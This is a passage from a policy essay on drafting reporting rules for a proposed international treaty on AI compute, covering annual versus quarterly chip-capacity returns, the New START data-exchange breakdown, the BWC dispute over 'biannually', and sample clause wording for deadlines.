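Secrecy is a stronger objection for countries with large military or intelligence programs. They might accept an annual total but refuse to report the date of each expansion. A demanding exchange can also collapse. After Russia stopped sending data under New START, the United States withheld its own, and the State Department reported that it no longer had a treaty baseline for judging Russia's warhead numbers. If rivals would accept only an annual exchange, that would be better than a quarterly one that neither side carried out.

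These objections are strongest for small sites and inexperienced governments. The treaty could let both file annually for the first two years while large sites followed the full schedule. Technology might also reduce the secrecy problem, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that methods for protecting information about chip use could also protect ownership declarations.

But as long as capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, an annual schedule cannot keep national totals accurate, even if governments file on time. If growth slowed to 20 percent a year, an annual return with a 30-day lag would never be more than about 22 percent too low, and the case for quarterly returns would be much weaker. A 25 percent trigger would then automatically produce less than one report a year, but the states would have to amend the treaty to change a fixed quarterly schedule. They could avoid an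 amendment by agreeing in advance to file less often if measured growth stayed below a certain rate.

### Dates, not adverbs

On 18 August 2026, BWC delegates in Geneva had to settle whether "biannually" meant twice a year or once every two years, according to CBW Events. A 2011 conference had encouraged states to provide information on international cooperation "at least biannually", and a 2016 conference had repeated the request. These reports are separate from CBM returns. People who had attended the conferences knew that the information was meant to be provided every other year, and states had filed on that basis. Delegates checked the six official language versions, found that only the English one was ambiguous, and agreed on clearer wording.

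The State Department uses "biannual" in the opposite sense, for New START data due twice a year. The treaty's protocol does not use the word and instead requires data within 30 days after the end of each six-month period. The first period begins on the first day of the month after the treaty enters into force. That happened on 5 February 2011, so the first period ran from 1 March to 31 August and the data were due by 30 September.

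"Quarterly" is less ambiguous but can still cause trouble, because a company's financial quarters may not match the calendar. "Promptly" and "regularly" set no deadline at all. A compute treaty could avoid these problems by listing the dates:

> Each State Party shall file a return within 30 days after the last day of each calendar quarter (the reference date). Each return shall state the chips installed at each site at the end of the reference date, Coordinated Universal Time.

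The clause on event reports needs the same precision. "Within 10 days of an expansion" could mean 10 days from when the operator receives, installs or first uses the chips. If the rule counts installed chips, the period should start on the day installation brings the site's capacity to the trigger. The clause should also specify calendar days, or the limit could be read as 10 working days, which is two weeks.
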